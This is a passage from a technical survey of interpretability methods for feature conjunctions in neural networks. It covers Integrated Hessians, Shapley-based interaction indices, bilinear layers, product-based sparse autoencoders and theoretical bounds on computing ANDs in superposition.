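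To measure accuracy, the researchers built a task with ten features in which the correct answer was a weighted sum of 20 pairwise interactions. Each method ranked the interactions by size. The researchers then replaced the highest-ranked ones with noise, retrained the network and recorded how fast its error grew. According to the paper's main text, Integrated Hessians beat every other method on all five kinds of interaction, but according to the appendix, the approximate Shapley index did equally well.

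Another test measured how well each method ranked the ten pairs of five features on individual inputs. When the interactions were products, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.991 for Integrated Hessians and 0.992 for the exact Shapley index. When they were maximums and minimums, the correlations fell to 0.313 and 0.271. The ordinary Hessian's correlation was close to zero in both cases. All three methods recovered the right order perfectly when the researchers averaged the size of each interaction over the whole dataset.

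The low scores for maximums and minimums matter here because the minimum of two on/off inputs is an AND. At least in this test, the method could identify which pairs interact in general but was unreliable at identifying which ones interacted on a particular input.

### How much credit the pair receives

Two conjunctions are simple enough to work out by hand. Take a = b = 1 as the input and zero as the baseline. The integrals then depend on α and β only through their product, u, which is the position on the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1). The product of two random numbers between 0 and 1 tends to be small, and its probability density is −ln u. The formula becomes

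Γ_ab = ∫₀¹ u · (−ln u) · ∂²f/∂a∂b(u, u) du

For f = ab, the mixed derivative is always 1 and the integral is ¼. The diagonal entries have no second-derivative part, but their first-derivative term is also ¼, so all four entries of the table are ¼.

For f = 2·ReLU(a + b − 1.5), the diagonal a = b = u crosses the bend at u = 0.75. As β grows, all the curvature concentrates at this point, and each off-diagonal entry approaches 0.75·ln(4/3), or about 0.216. Each diagonal entry has the same curvature part plus about 0.068 from the slope beyond the bend, for a total of about 0.284. The four entries again add up to 1.

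Both functions are ANDs, so the whole output depends on the conjunction. Integrated Hessians assigns the pair 50% of the credit for the product and 43% for the neuron, counting both off-diagonal entries. The rest goes to the single features, although neither has any effect by itself. For the neuron of Hänni and colleagues, ReLU(a + b − 1), the pair gets 35%.

These numbers are calculated correctly. Γ_aa measures how much the value of a contributed to the share of a, and in an AND that share does depend on a. But the label "main effect" is misleading, because it suggests that a does something without b.

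Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, define a pure interaction as a function that depends on all the features in a group and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. They argue that a method for scoring pairs should give all the credit for a pure interaction of two features to that pair, but Integrated Hessians doesn't. They show that for a product of powers, it gives the pair a share equal to twice the product of the two exponents, divided by the square of their sum. For a¹⁰⁰·b, the pair gets 200/10,201, or about 2%, and about 98% goes to a alone, even though this function is the same AND as before at the four on/off combinations.

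Integrated Hessians does worse on the minimum, min(a, b). Along the line from zero to a = 1 and b = 0.9, b is always the smaller input, so the function equals b and never bends. In the limit of no smoothing, Integrated Hessians attributes all of the output to b and none to the pair. But removing either input would reduce the output to zero, so the joint effect is the full 0.9.

If a and b are both 1, the line runs along the bend. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that integrated gradients is undefined in such a case, using the maximum as their example. The minimum can be written as a − ReLU(a − b), and replacing the ReLU with SoftPlus gives a defined result, but one that depends on the amount of smoothing. Each off-diagonal entry is β/16, which is 0.625 for β = 10 and 6.25 for β = 100. The entries still sum to 1, so the diagonal entries are negative at both values of β. The score of a real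 conjunction can therefore be zero or arbitrarily large, depending on where the line passes.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a repair called augmented Integrated Hessians. It first measures the pure effect of every feature and every pair directly, by setting the other features to the baseline. It then uses Integrated Hessians only to divide up what remains, which involves three or more features. For both AND functions, this assigns all the credit to the pair. The repair works because it replaces a pair's second derivative with the joint effect.

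### Switching features on and off

Other methods use joint effects from the start. The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues treats every feature as either present or absent. For a set T of other features that are already present, they define

δ_ij F(T) = F(T with i and j) − F(T with i) − F(T with j) + F(T)

This is the joint effect of i and j when the features in T are present. T is the set of features that come before both i and j in a random ordering of all the features. The pair's score is the average of δ_ij over all orderings, and a single feature's score is its effect when no other feature is present. For either AND function, the pair scores 1 and each single feature scores 0.

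Dhamdhere and colleagues also prove that the index is an integral of second derivatives. If each feature is present with probability t, the index is the integral of the mixed derivative of the average output as t goes from 0 to 1, weighted by 2(1 − t). For an AND of two features, the mixed derivative is 1 and the weights add up to 1. The weights in Integrated Hessians, u·(−ln u), add up to only ¼ per entry, which explains the missing credit for ab.

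In a model that judged film reviews, the negation in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" accounted for about 78% of the total change in the output. The word "crisp" also interacted strongly with the "A" in front of it. Dhamdhere and colleagues explain that "A" marked the beginning of a review, where "crisp" counted for more. This interaction is real, but it isn't a conjunction of two meanings.

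The main drawback is that an exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the features, and 32 features have over four billion subsets. Dhamdhere and colleagues used integrated gradients to select a few influential words and calculated interactions only among those. This shortcut can discard pairs it should find, such as the two features in the XOR example, which both have a share of zero and wouldn't be selected.

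The index also handles larger conjunctions poorly. If the output is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, the last term is nonzero only when all three features are, but the index splits it into c/3 for each of the three pairs. A user who sees c/3 for x₁ and x₂ could conclude that they interact even without x₃. The older Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, which adds up to 1.5c instead of c.

AND interactions, also known as Harsanyi dividends after the economist John Harsanyi, avoid this by giving every group of features its own score. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, define the score of a group S as

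I_S = Σ_{S′⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|S′|) · v(S′)

where v(S′) is the model's output when only the words in S′ are visible. For a pair, this is the joint effect with every other word masked. Their example is "He is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. A three-way conjunction gets a single score for its group of three, and none of the smaller groups gets any credit.

The methods compare as follows for a product of two features and a product of three, with every feature set to 1 and a baseline of zero. The two off-diagonal entries of Integrated Hessians are counted together.

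| Method | ab: each feature | ab: the pair | abc: each feature | abc: each pair | abc: the triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 2/9 | no score |
| Augmented Integrated Hessians | 0 | 1 | 1/9 | 2/9 | no score |
| Shapley-Taylor, pairs only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | no score |
| AND interactions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Butler and colleagues extend Integrated Hessians to triples by applying integrated gradients a third time. They tested this on a known formula with eight inputs and terms such as 3x₁x₂x₃ and x₅x₆, and recovered the right groups from 500 noisy samples. But the division of credit is still a problem. For the product abc, the third-order table has 27 equal entries, and only six of them involve all three features, so the triple gets 22% of the credit.

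Qin and colleagues add OR interactions to keep the list of scores short. With AND scores alone, an OR of two words needs three scores, 1 for each word and −1 for the pair. A single OR score can replace all three.

They also rely on a theorem that the scores reproduce the model's output exactly for every way of masking the words. From this they conclude that the interactions can be considered the patterns that make up the model's internal logic. The theorem doesn't support a conclusion this strong, because n words give 2ⁿ masked inputs and 2ⁿ AND scores, so the scores can fit any function exactly, including one with random outputs.

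Their evidence that few scores are large is more informative, since a random function wouldn't have this property. They could closely approximate the model's outputs using only the largest 3% or 5% of the scores. But a 13-word question has 16,384 AND and OR scores, so 3% is about 490.

Qin and colleagues then made small changes to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers", and compared the large scores before and after. When the model's answer changed, about half of the scores changed sign, and at most 7% kept both their sign and their approximate size. Most scores were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. In a question about animals, the score for "lay" and "eggs" only went from 0.62 to 0.61, but the score for the group "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. An interaction measured on a single prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the model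 handles the same words in general.

### Second derivatives between dictionary features

All of these methods need a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods for scoring single features and concludes that none is free of assumptions, since the scores depend on choices such as the baseline and the path from it. Scores for pairs of features depend on the same choices. To represent an absent word, researchers have used a mask token, a vector of zeros or an average over the training data, and each can give a different result.

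Dictionary features have a more natural baseline, because a strength of zero means that the feature is absent. But setting all the features to zero leaves only the decoder's constant offset, an activation that the model may never produce on real text.

The formula for the second derivatives follows from the closed-form Jacobian of Farnik and colleagues, in which only the slope φ′(z_ℓ) of each neuron ℓ varies while the same features stay active. If a second input feature, m, increases by a small amount, z_ℓ changes by (W₁·W_dec)_ℓm times that amount. Differentiating the Jacobian's entry for output feature i and input feature j with respect to m therefore gives

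H_i,jm = Σ_ℓ (W_enc·W₂)_iℓ · φ″(z_ℓ) · (W₁·W_dec)_ℓj · (W₁·W_dec)_ℓm

A neuron contributes to the entry for j and m only if both input features affect it, it affects the output feature, and its input falls on a curved part of its activation function. Contributions from different neurons can cancel. For ReLU, φ″ is zero away from the bend, so every entry in the table is zero. For GELU, φ″ is about 0.8 at z = 0, but its magnitude is only about 0.03 at z = ±3.

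With 32 active features on each side, the table has 32³ = 32,768 entries per token, of which 16,896 are distinct because the order of j and m makes no difference. A batch of 1,000 tokens takes about 131 megabytes, compared with about 4 megabytes for the Jacobian. If the MLP has 4,000 neurons, filling the table takes about 131 million multiplications per token once the fixed weights are known, 32 times as many as the Jacobian. That is manageable for a sample of text, but training on hundreds of millions of tokens would take a lot of compute.

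The larger difficulty is that the table describes behavior only near the feature values at one token. For the AND neuron with SoftPlus and β = 10, z = 0.5 when both inputs are present. This is past the neuron's bend, and the mixed derivative is only about 0.13, compared with 5 at the bend. The Hessian entry for a conjunction can therefore be very small at a token where the conjunction is clearly active.

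Integrated Hessians deals with this by averaging the table along the line from the baseline. Janizek and colleagues found that fewer than 300 points were usually enough, and often about 50 were, but each point requires a new table. The entries also may not add up to the total change, because the TopK step after the MLP can make an output feature jump from zero to a positive value, and derivatives don't include jumps. Using the output feature's value before TopK avoids this problem.

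Farnik and colleagues measured second derivatives, but they varied only one input feature at a time, so their measurements leave out every mixed entry of the Hessian.

Penalising interactions during training is possible in principle. In *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary networks with a penalty on the Shapley interaction index. They had found that interactions were usually stronger on examples a network had overfitted, and the penalty improved performance. However, they wanted a more accurate network and didn't train a dictionary. None of the work described so far trains a dictionary with a penalty on the feature Hessian.

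Such a penalty might not make conjunctions easier to find. Suppose an MLP combines a river feature and a bank feature into a riverbank feature. The input dictionary could reduce the penalty by learning one feature for tokens where rivers and banks occur together. The MLP would then appear to copy this feature, and the table would have no entry for the pair, even though the MLP still computes the conjunction.

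## The case for models and dictionaries with explicit products

The Hessian of an ordinary MLP changes from token to token, so second-derivative methods smooth the network or average along a path. An alternative is to use a layer whose only nonlinear operation is multiplying pairs of numbers. The second derivatives of such a layer are constants, and researchers can calculate them from the weights without running the model on any text.

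Some researchers therefore build products into the model, while others build them into the dictionary that describes its activations, without changing the model. Both approaches give a list of weighted feature pairs, but the weights mean different things.

### Bilinear MLPs

Pearce and colleagues study a gated MLP without the nonlinear function in its gate:

MLP(x) = P·((W·x) ⊙ (V·x))

W and V each give every neuron one number. The neuron multiplies the two, and P combines the products into an output vector. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper in favour of such layers, credits the idea to Sharkey (2023), who pointed out that a three-dimensional table of weights fully describes what the layer does.

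A neuron with input weights w and v has the value (w·x)(v·x), which equals xᵀ(wvᵀ)x. The matrix wvᵀ is the neuron's interaction matrix. Its entry in row j and column m is the weight of the product x_j·x_m. The interaction matrix Q for an output feature is the sum of all the neurons' matrices, each weighted by the neuron's effect on that feature.

Since x_j·x_m and x_m·x_j are the same number, a weight of 1 in one of Q's entries (j, m) and (m, j) and 0 in the other has the same effect as ½ in each. Pearce and colleagues therefore average Q with its transpose, which keeps only the symmetric part of Q and leaves the output unchanged on every input.

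These entries still refer to pairs of coordinates, which mean little individually. To change to features, replace x with its SAE reconstruction W_dec·z. The value of output feature i, before its own activation function, is then

h_i(z) = Σ_j Σ_m T_i,jm · z_j · z_m, with T_i,jm = d_jᵀ·Q_i·d_m

where d_j is the decoder direction of input feature j. The full table T is the interaction tensor. Differentiating twice gives

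∂²h_i/∂z_j∂z_m = 2·T_i,jm

The factor of 2 appears because each pair occurs twice in the sum, once in each order. The right-hand side doesn't contain z, so the Hessian is the same for every input, and Integrated Hessians would have no varying curvature to average. If the decoder has an offset, h_i gains linear and constant terms, but the second derivatives stay the same.

The joint effect of two features on h_i is also exact, equal to 2·T_i,jm times the product of their strengths. It doesn't depend on which other features are active, because a single bilinear layer has no products of three features.

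In a small example, an activation vector has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and a layer computes ¼x₁² − ¼x₂². The river feature has direction (1, 1) and strength a, and the bank feature has direction (1, −1) and strength b. Then x₁ = a + b and x₂ = a − b.

| a | b | x₁ | x₂ | ¼x₁² − ¼x₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

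The layer computes a·b, which is an AND, although neither of its two neurons computes one. The conjunction is visible only with the right features. In the original coordinates, the interaction matrix has ¼ and −¼ on the diagonal and no cross terms. In feature coordinates, its diagonal entries are 0 and its two off-diagonal entries are ½, so the Hessian has 1 in those off-diagonal entries.

The tensor describes the layer exactly, but the quality of the features depends on the dictionaries. A large entry can also have no visible effect if other feature pairs push the same output feature below the TopK cutoff.

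The tensor's size is another difficulty. Pearce and colleagues used dictionaries of about 2,000 features on each side of a layer, which already gives around 4.3 billion different entries. With 30 features active on each side, only 13,950 of those entries matter on a given token. In practice, reading the tensor means starting from an output feature of interest and looking at its largest entries.

### The negation circuit

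Pearce and colleagues did this in a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Two output features in layer 4 are active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One, which they call the not-good feature, raises the probability of a positive next word, such as "good" or "safe". The other, the not-bad feature, raises the probability of a negative one, such as "bad" or "sad". The two features' directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

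The strongest interactions behind the not-good feature involve two groups of input features, one that marks negation and one that promotes negative words. In these top interactions, every product of a negation feature and a negative-word feature has a positive weight, while the product of a feature with itself has almost no weight. So neither group activates the output alone. If a story has made "sad" a likely word and the current token is "not", the two shift the prediction towards something like "happy".

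One positive-sentiment feature also appears among the top interactions, with a weight of the opposite sign. The circuit is therefore a little more than an AND, because negation reverses the effect of sentiment in either direction. All of these weights are far larger than typical ones, which have a standard deviation of 0.004.

The eigenvectors of the interaction matrix give a more compact description. They are perpendicular directions v_k with weights λ_k, the eigenvalues, such that

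xᵀQx = Σ_k λ_k·(v_k·x)²

In the river and bank example, the eigenvectors are the two coordinate axes and the eigenvalues are ¼ and −¼. Either feature alone has the same size along both axes, so the squares cancel. When both features are present, they add up along the axis with the positive eigenvalue and cancel along the other. The not-good feature has the same pattern, with two outlying eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66. One would expect a product of two separate directions to give a pair of roughly equal and opposite eigenvalues.

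These two eigenvectors alone predict the strength of the not-good feature with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on tokens where it is active, so they account for a bit less than half of its variation overall and a bit more than half when it is active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. A bilinear layer's weights specify which products it computes, so there is little doubt that the layer multiplies these features. But the researchers do not report removing the interactions to see how the model's predicted next word changes.

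### How few directions an output feature needs

Pearce and colleagues repeated the eigenvector approximation for many output features in the story model and in two larger models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 on tokens where the feature was active. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75.

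These results depend heavily on how long the SAE was trained. In one comparison on the largest model, 16 times as much training raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59. Ordinary measures of SAE quality barely changed. Reconstruction error, for example, fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Features that look complicated may therefore come from an undertrained dictionary, which is hard to detect with the usual metrics.

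A low-rank matrix can also involve many features. Each eigenvector is a direction in activation space, and hundreds of dictionary features may point partly along it. Pearce and colleagues note that eigenvectors needn't have a single meaning, particularly when there are many of them, because they have to be perpendicular even if the meaningful directions are not.

The method did well, though, in a test with a known answer. An earlier interpretability challenge had asked people to find the hidden rule behind a classifier of handwritten digits. The rule was to answer "true" for images that resembled either one picture of a 1 or its photographic negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task, and its weights had one large positive eigenvalue. The corresponding eigenvector computed an image's similarity to the picture, and squaring that similarity gave high scores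 to both the picture and its negative. The network needed constant terms to learn the task well, because a pure product layer can't represent a threshold.

### The price of a bilinear model

None of this applies directly to existing language models, so the case for bilinear layers depends on how much worse models perform with them. Pearce and colleagues compared them with SwiGLU, the gated layer that many current models use, in small models trained on the children's stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the bilinear model's loss was 1.337 and SwiGLU's was 1.321. SwiGLU needed 6% less data to match the bilinear model. With equal training time, the bilinear model's loss was 1.337 and SwiGLU's was 1.336.

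Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained models with about 500 million parameters on web text and found practically no difference between the two kinds of MLP. Riggs also replaced the softmax in attention with a product, which made the whole model close to a polynomial. This version needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss, and its attention layers had extra parameters. Riggs estimates that product-based attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than standard attention. The product versions did much worse in smaller models, which Riggs attributes to training settings that other people had tuned for standard attention.

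Pearce and colleagues also tried converting an existing model. SwiGLU uses the function z·sigmoid(βz), which becomes the linear function z/2 when β is zero. They gradually lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens of further training in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, then trained it for another 280 million tokens. The loss ended up about 0.05 higher than in a copy given the same further training with β unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking. Conversion takes little compute compared with training a new model, but the converted model may not compute things the same way as the original.

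Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, avoid retraining by calculating the quadratic function that best fits an ordinary MLP. They assume Gaussian inputs, so the necessary averages can be computed from the weights. For such inputs, the quadratic part of the best fit is half the average Hessian over the whole distribution. *SmoothHess* also averages Hessians over a Gaussian, but only around one input at a time.

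The quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of a one-hidden-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. Belrose and Rigg modelled the images as a mixture of Gaussians and found the exact quadratic solution too computationally demanding, so they adjusted a simpler fit by ordinary training. Language-model activations are a harder case because an AND neuron that is active on one token in ten thousand adds very little to an average Hessian, and a fit could explain nearly all of the variance while missing it.

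### Products across several layers

A single bilinear layer can multiply two features at a time. The next layer multiplies these products together, so a stack of L layers can contain products of up to 2ᴸ inputs, or eight for three layers.

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) trained stacks of this kind to recognise photographed house numbers. A three-layer stack reached 85.4% accuracy, against 87.3% for a comparable ReLU network. By working backwards and forwards through the whole stack, they removed about 70% of its internal dimensions without losing accuracy. The interaction matrices of the first two layers were sparse, and about 90% of their weight was on products with a constant input. Multiplying a feature by a constant only rescales it, so these layers mostly added features together. Nearly all the multiplication between features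 took place in the last layer.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find few conjunctions, but the network is tiny. A commenter on Riggs's post mentioned earlier work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that tried to split ordinary networks into terms of different orders. Riggs agreed that splitting product-based models this way would also fail, because the number of terms grows exponentially with depth.

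Some questions can be answered without listing the terms. Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric tensors match, and Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, extend this to a similarity score for whole networks. They trained an image classifier with a backdoor, so that a small black diamond in the corner made it answer "9". The backdoor worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 81%.

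They then measured how sharply each similarity score separated versions of the network from before and after the backdoor. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a difference of only 0.09, while the score from the weights gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for "9". Here the weights reveal a rule that the available data never trigger. However, the score doesn't identify which parts of the network are responsible, and it works only for models made of products.

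Another approach works with an ordinary transformer. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes TensorLens, which rewrites the entire transformer, including attention and normalization, as one large table that acts linearly on the input. But the table depends on the input, so, like a Jacobian, it would have to be recalculated for every text.

### PolySAE: products in the decoder

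If the activation for "Starbucks" isn't the sum of a star direction and a coffee direction, an ordinary SAE either needs a separate Starbucks feature or leaves an error. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, let the decoder multiply features instead:

x̂ = b + A·z + λ₂·B(z⊗z) + λ₃·Γ(z⊗z⊗z)

The encoder that produces z is the usual linear map followed by ReLU and a sparsity rule such as TopK, so each feature still corresponds to a direction. A·z is the usual decoder. The symbol ⊗ means taking all products, so B has a column for every pair of features and Γ has one for every triple. Training also sets the numbers λ₂ and λ₃, and if both are zero the model is an ordinary SAE.

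With 16,384 features and activations of 768 numbers, a separate direction for each pair would take about 100 billion parameters. Koromilas and colleagues therefore use a low-rank version, in which the quadratic term is

λ₂ · Σ_r (Σ_i U_ir·z_i)² · c_r

Each of about 64 shared modes, indexed by r, sums the active features with weights U_ir, squares the sum, and adds the result along an output direction c_r. Expanding the square gives the product of features i and j a weight of 2·U_ir·U_jr. The cubic term uses cubes in the same way. The linear part of the decoder also uses the matrix U, whose columns are perpendicular. For GPT-2 small, the quadratic and cubic terms add about 3% to the SAE's parameters. The drawback is that millions of feature pairs have to share the same 64 output directions.

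In the star × coffee example, a feature for "star" and another for "coffee" and "tea" are active on "Starbucks", and their product has a large weight. An ordinary SAE's feature in the same place responds to "Apple" and "Google". Other strong pairs are "surgery" with transgender topics, in a sentence about gender reassignment surgery, and "genetic" with "mod", in "genetically-modified". Koromilas and colleagues describe this as binding, although the product doesn't record which property belongs to which object.

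The PolySAE paper tested its method on four models with up to 2 billion parameters and three sparsity rules. It measured feature quality by choosing the best feature for each of several classification tasks, such as telling languages or news topics apart, and calculating that feature's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. PolySAE's average was about 8 percentage points higher. The gain was 11 to 12 points on GPT-2 small but only 1 to 5 on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model.

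When the classifier may use five features instead of one, the average lead shrinks to between 5 and 6 points. This figure comes from adding the paper's reported improvements to the one-feature scores. With TopK on Gemma, the ordinary SAE is about 7 points ahead.

Reconstruction error is a more direct test of whether activations contain products, and PolySAE has no clear advantage on it. Its error was higher than the ordinary SAE's in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and the same in two, and most of the differences were small. If products of features made up much of what linear decoders miss, the extra terms should have reduced the error. The F1 scores measure single features from the encoder and don't involve the products. Training with product terms seems to lead to better features, but this is only indirect evidence that the products are real.

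Koromilas and colleagues also checked whether the decoder simply gives large weights to features that often occur together. Across pairs of features in GPT-2 small, the interaction weights had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the pair was active together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE features.

The low figure rules out simple copying of co-occurrence. But random weights would also have a correlation near zero, and covariance measures how features vary together, so its high figure is expected. Better evidence comes from a test in which a language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 70,000 of the stronger pairs on how well they matched a sensible compound concept. Of these, 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9. The paper's main text doesn't give the rate for random pairs, which we would need to interpret the 12%.

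In a steering test, the researchers added the directions of two features to GPT-2's activations and checked whether the compound concept became a more likely next word. Steering with PolySAE's features for Canada and oil produced text about the Keystone XL pipeline, while steering with the ordinary SAE's features produced text that mentioned the Trans Mountain pipeline. PolySAE did better than the ordinary SAE on 21 of 27 concepts. However, the added vector was the sum of the two linear directions, without the quadratic term, so the experiment supports the features but doesn't test the products.

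Even a perfect PolySAE would differ from a bilinear MLP in what it explains. Its star × coffee term means that an activation containing both features also contains a third component, but not that some layer took star and coffee as inputs and multiplied them. An early layer may have recognised the name "Starbucks" from its spelling and written all three components at once.

### Products in the encoder

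Other dictionaries use multiplication to detect features. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov et al., 2025) introduces KronSAE, whose encoder builds an AND into every feature. The encoder measures the activation along fewer directions than there are features. Each feature combines two of these measurements, u and v, and has strength √(u·v) if both are positive and zero otherwise.

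In one version of KronSAE, 8,192 directions produce 16,384 features. KronSAE can cut the encoder's computation by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of the explained variance. It also reduces absorption, a common fault in which a general feature misses cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a "starts with L" feature may not activate on "lion" because a separate lion feature does.

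But the parts of these conjunctions are harder to interpret than the results. Kurochkin and colleagues found that a single direction often had several distinct meanings, and only combining it with another direction narrowed them down. A riverbank feature in such a dictionary could therefore combine two directions that have no clear meaning of their own, rather than a river feature and a bank feature.

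Bilinear autoencoders make every feature a quadratic function of the activation x. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025), a feature's strength is (l·x)(r·x), the product of two linear measurements of x. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct x·xᵀ, which contains all the pairwise products of coordinates, instead of x itself. A vector of 1,000 numbers has a million such products, but an algebraic shortcut gives the reconstruction error without computing each one. One of the features reported in the paper corresponds to the negation of verbs.

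Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, allow each feature to be a weighted sum of several squared measurements. The sum of two squares, which they describe as a conjunction detector for two directions, isn't one by the definition used here. If the directions are perpendicular and the feature strengths are a and b, the sum is a² + b², which gives 0, 1, 1 and 2 at the four on/off combinations, so its joint effect is zero. A threshold of 1.5 would turn it into an AND for on/off inputs, but one very strong feature could pass the threshold alone. A difference of two squares can be a true product, as in the river and bank example.

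On a small Qwen 3.5 model, sums of several squares reconstructed the products better than single squares did at every layer tested. Many of the resulting features trace out curved or clustered shapes in a few dimensions, such as one that separates "for example" from other uses of "for". But the individual features are unstable, so which products appear in the dictionary depends partly on the training settings. Autoencoders that differed only in sparsity penalty strength shared 15 to 50% of their individual features, while the overall spaces they covered agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues haven't yet removed any of these features from a running model to test whether it uses them.

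## The case that conjunctions are spread over many neurons

One neuron can compute a riverbank feature from a river feature and a bank feature. But 32,000 features form about 512 million pairs, and an MLP in a small language model has only a few thousand neurons. If the model computes conjunctions for even a small fraction of these pairs, many of the conjunctions have to share neurons. On this view, there may be no small set of weights that computes a given conjunction, because the weights that compute it also help compute many others.

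### The Universal-AND problem

Hänni and colleagues study neuron sharing with a task called Universal-AND. The input is m features, each 0 or 1, with at most s of them equal to 1 at once. The network has a single layer of d ReLU neurons. It succeeds if, for every pair of features, some weighted sum of the neurons gives their AND to within a small error ε. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, and the direct solution uses a separate neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1), for each pair of features a and b.

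Hänni and colleagues' construction needs far fewer neurons when m is very large. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with weight 1. Its bias is −1, so it is active when at least two of those inputs are on. To read off the AND of a and b, one averages all the neurons that read both.

Suppose there are 1,000 neurons and each reads an input with probability 0.1. On average, ten neurons read both a and b. If only a and b are on, all ten output 1, so their average is 1. If a is on with a third input, c, the average should be 0, but about one of the ten neurons also reads c and outputs 1, so the average is about 0.1. If c and a fourth input are on instead, the error falls to about 0.01, because only neurons that read all four inputs contribute to it.

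Each AND in this example uses about ten neurons, and a neuron that reads ten inputs contributes to 45 ANDs. The errors stay small only because few inputs are on at once. Hänni and colleagues set the connection probability to log²m/√d, which makes the worst error proportional to s²·log²m/√d.

### How many neurons are enough

The required number of neurons depends on the task. The first three rows below are from Hänni and colleagues, for fixed s and ε, and the last two are from *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024). All the rows describe growth for large m and omit constant factors. The second and third also omit logarithmic factors.

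| Task | Neurons |
|---|---|
| All pairs of m inputs, each input supplied separately | log⁸m are enough |
| All pairs of m inputs, inputs in superposition | √m are enough |
| Many layers of logic, m gates per layer | m^(2/3) are enough |
| Any chosen list of m′ ANDs, inputs and outputs in superposition | √m′ · log m′ are enough |
| The same task | at least √(m′ · log m′) are necessary |

In their abstract, Hänni and colleagues give m^(2/3) as the number of neurons needed for Universal-AND with inputs in superposition, but their theorem for a single layer gives only √m. They need m^(2/3) for deep networks, where they follow each AND layer with one that pushes the values back towards 0 and 1 so that small readout errors don't grow from layer to layer.

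The hidden constants and logarithms can be very large. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸m, with logarithms to base 2, is about 25 billion for a million inputs. Using one neuron per pair would take only 20 times as many neurons.

Adler and Shavit get their lower bound by counting. If a network design can compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs, depending on how its weights are set, then different lists need different weights, so the weights must contain enough information to specify the list. A million ANDs can be put in 1,000,000! orders, and specifying one of them takes about 18.5 million bits. With two square weight matrices and 8 bits per weight, the network needs at least 1,075 neurons per layer.

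This is compatible with the √m result, which allows far fewer neurons than ANDs, because Universal-AND is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute. The information that distinguishes the pairs is in the readout, which has separate weights for every pair, and the neuron count doesn't include these weights. Adler and Shavit's network, by contrast, has to pack its outputs back into a narrow vector that the next layer can use.

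Their own construction gives each AND a random group of neurons, called an output channel, and sends both inputs to it. For inputs that take part in many ANDs, it instead gives each input a random group of neurons and reuses that group for all the input's partners. The basic version allows only two active inputs at a time. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by up to about v·2ᵛ·log m. The dictionaries of Farnik and colleagues have 32 active features at a time. With v = 32, v·2ᵛ alone is about 137 billion, so the guarantee has no practical value there.

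Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, study how wide the input vector has to be if every AND gets its own neuron. They give m features random directions, switch on k of them, and test each pair by adding the readings along its two directions and applying a threshold. With the best common threshold, the width at which all the ANDs become correct at once is approximately

k·(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²

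For k = 32 and m = 32,000, this is about 5,000 dimensions. Using the midpoint threshold of 1.5 and requiring the expected number of errors to vanish raises it to about 7,100. The requirement on the expected number is stricter because one feature with an unusually high false reading can cause errors in many pairs at once.

The formula is exact only in the limit of large k and m. These figures are therefore rough, but they are well above the 1,024 dimensions of Pythia-410m. A model of that size with comparable features probably couldn't compute every possible AND correctly in this way, but it could still compute some useful ones or tolerate some errors.

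### The circuit that training found

Newgas trained networks on Universal-AND to see whether they would find the sparse construction. The main experiments used 100 inputs with exactly three on at a time, 1,000 ReLU neurons, and a linear readout with separate weights for each pair of inputs. The inputs were supplied separately, so only neurons were scarce.

The trained weights were not sparse. Almost every weight from an input to a neuron took one of two values, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, with roughly three quarters at 0.1. The two values appeared to be assigned to inputs at random. Every neuron therefore depends on every input, and the readout uses every neuron for every AND.

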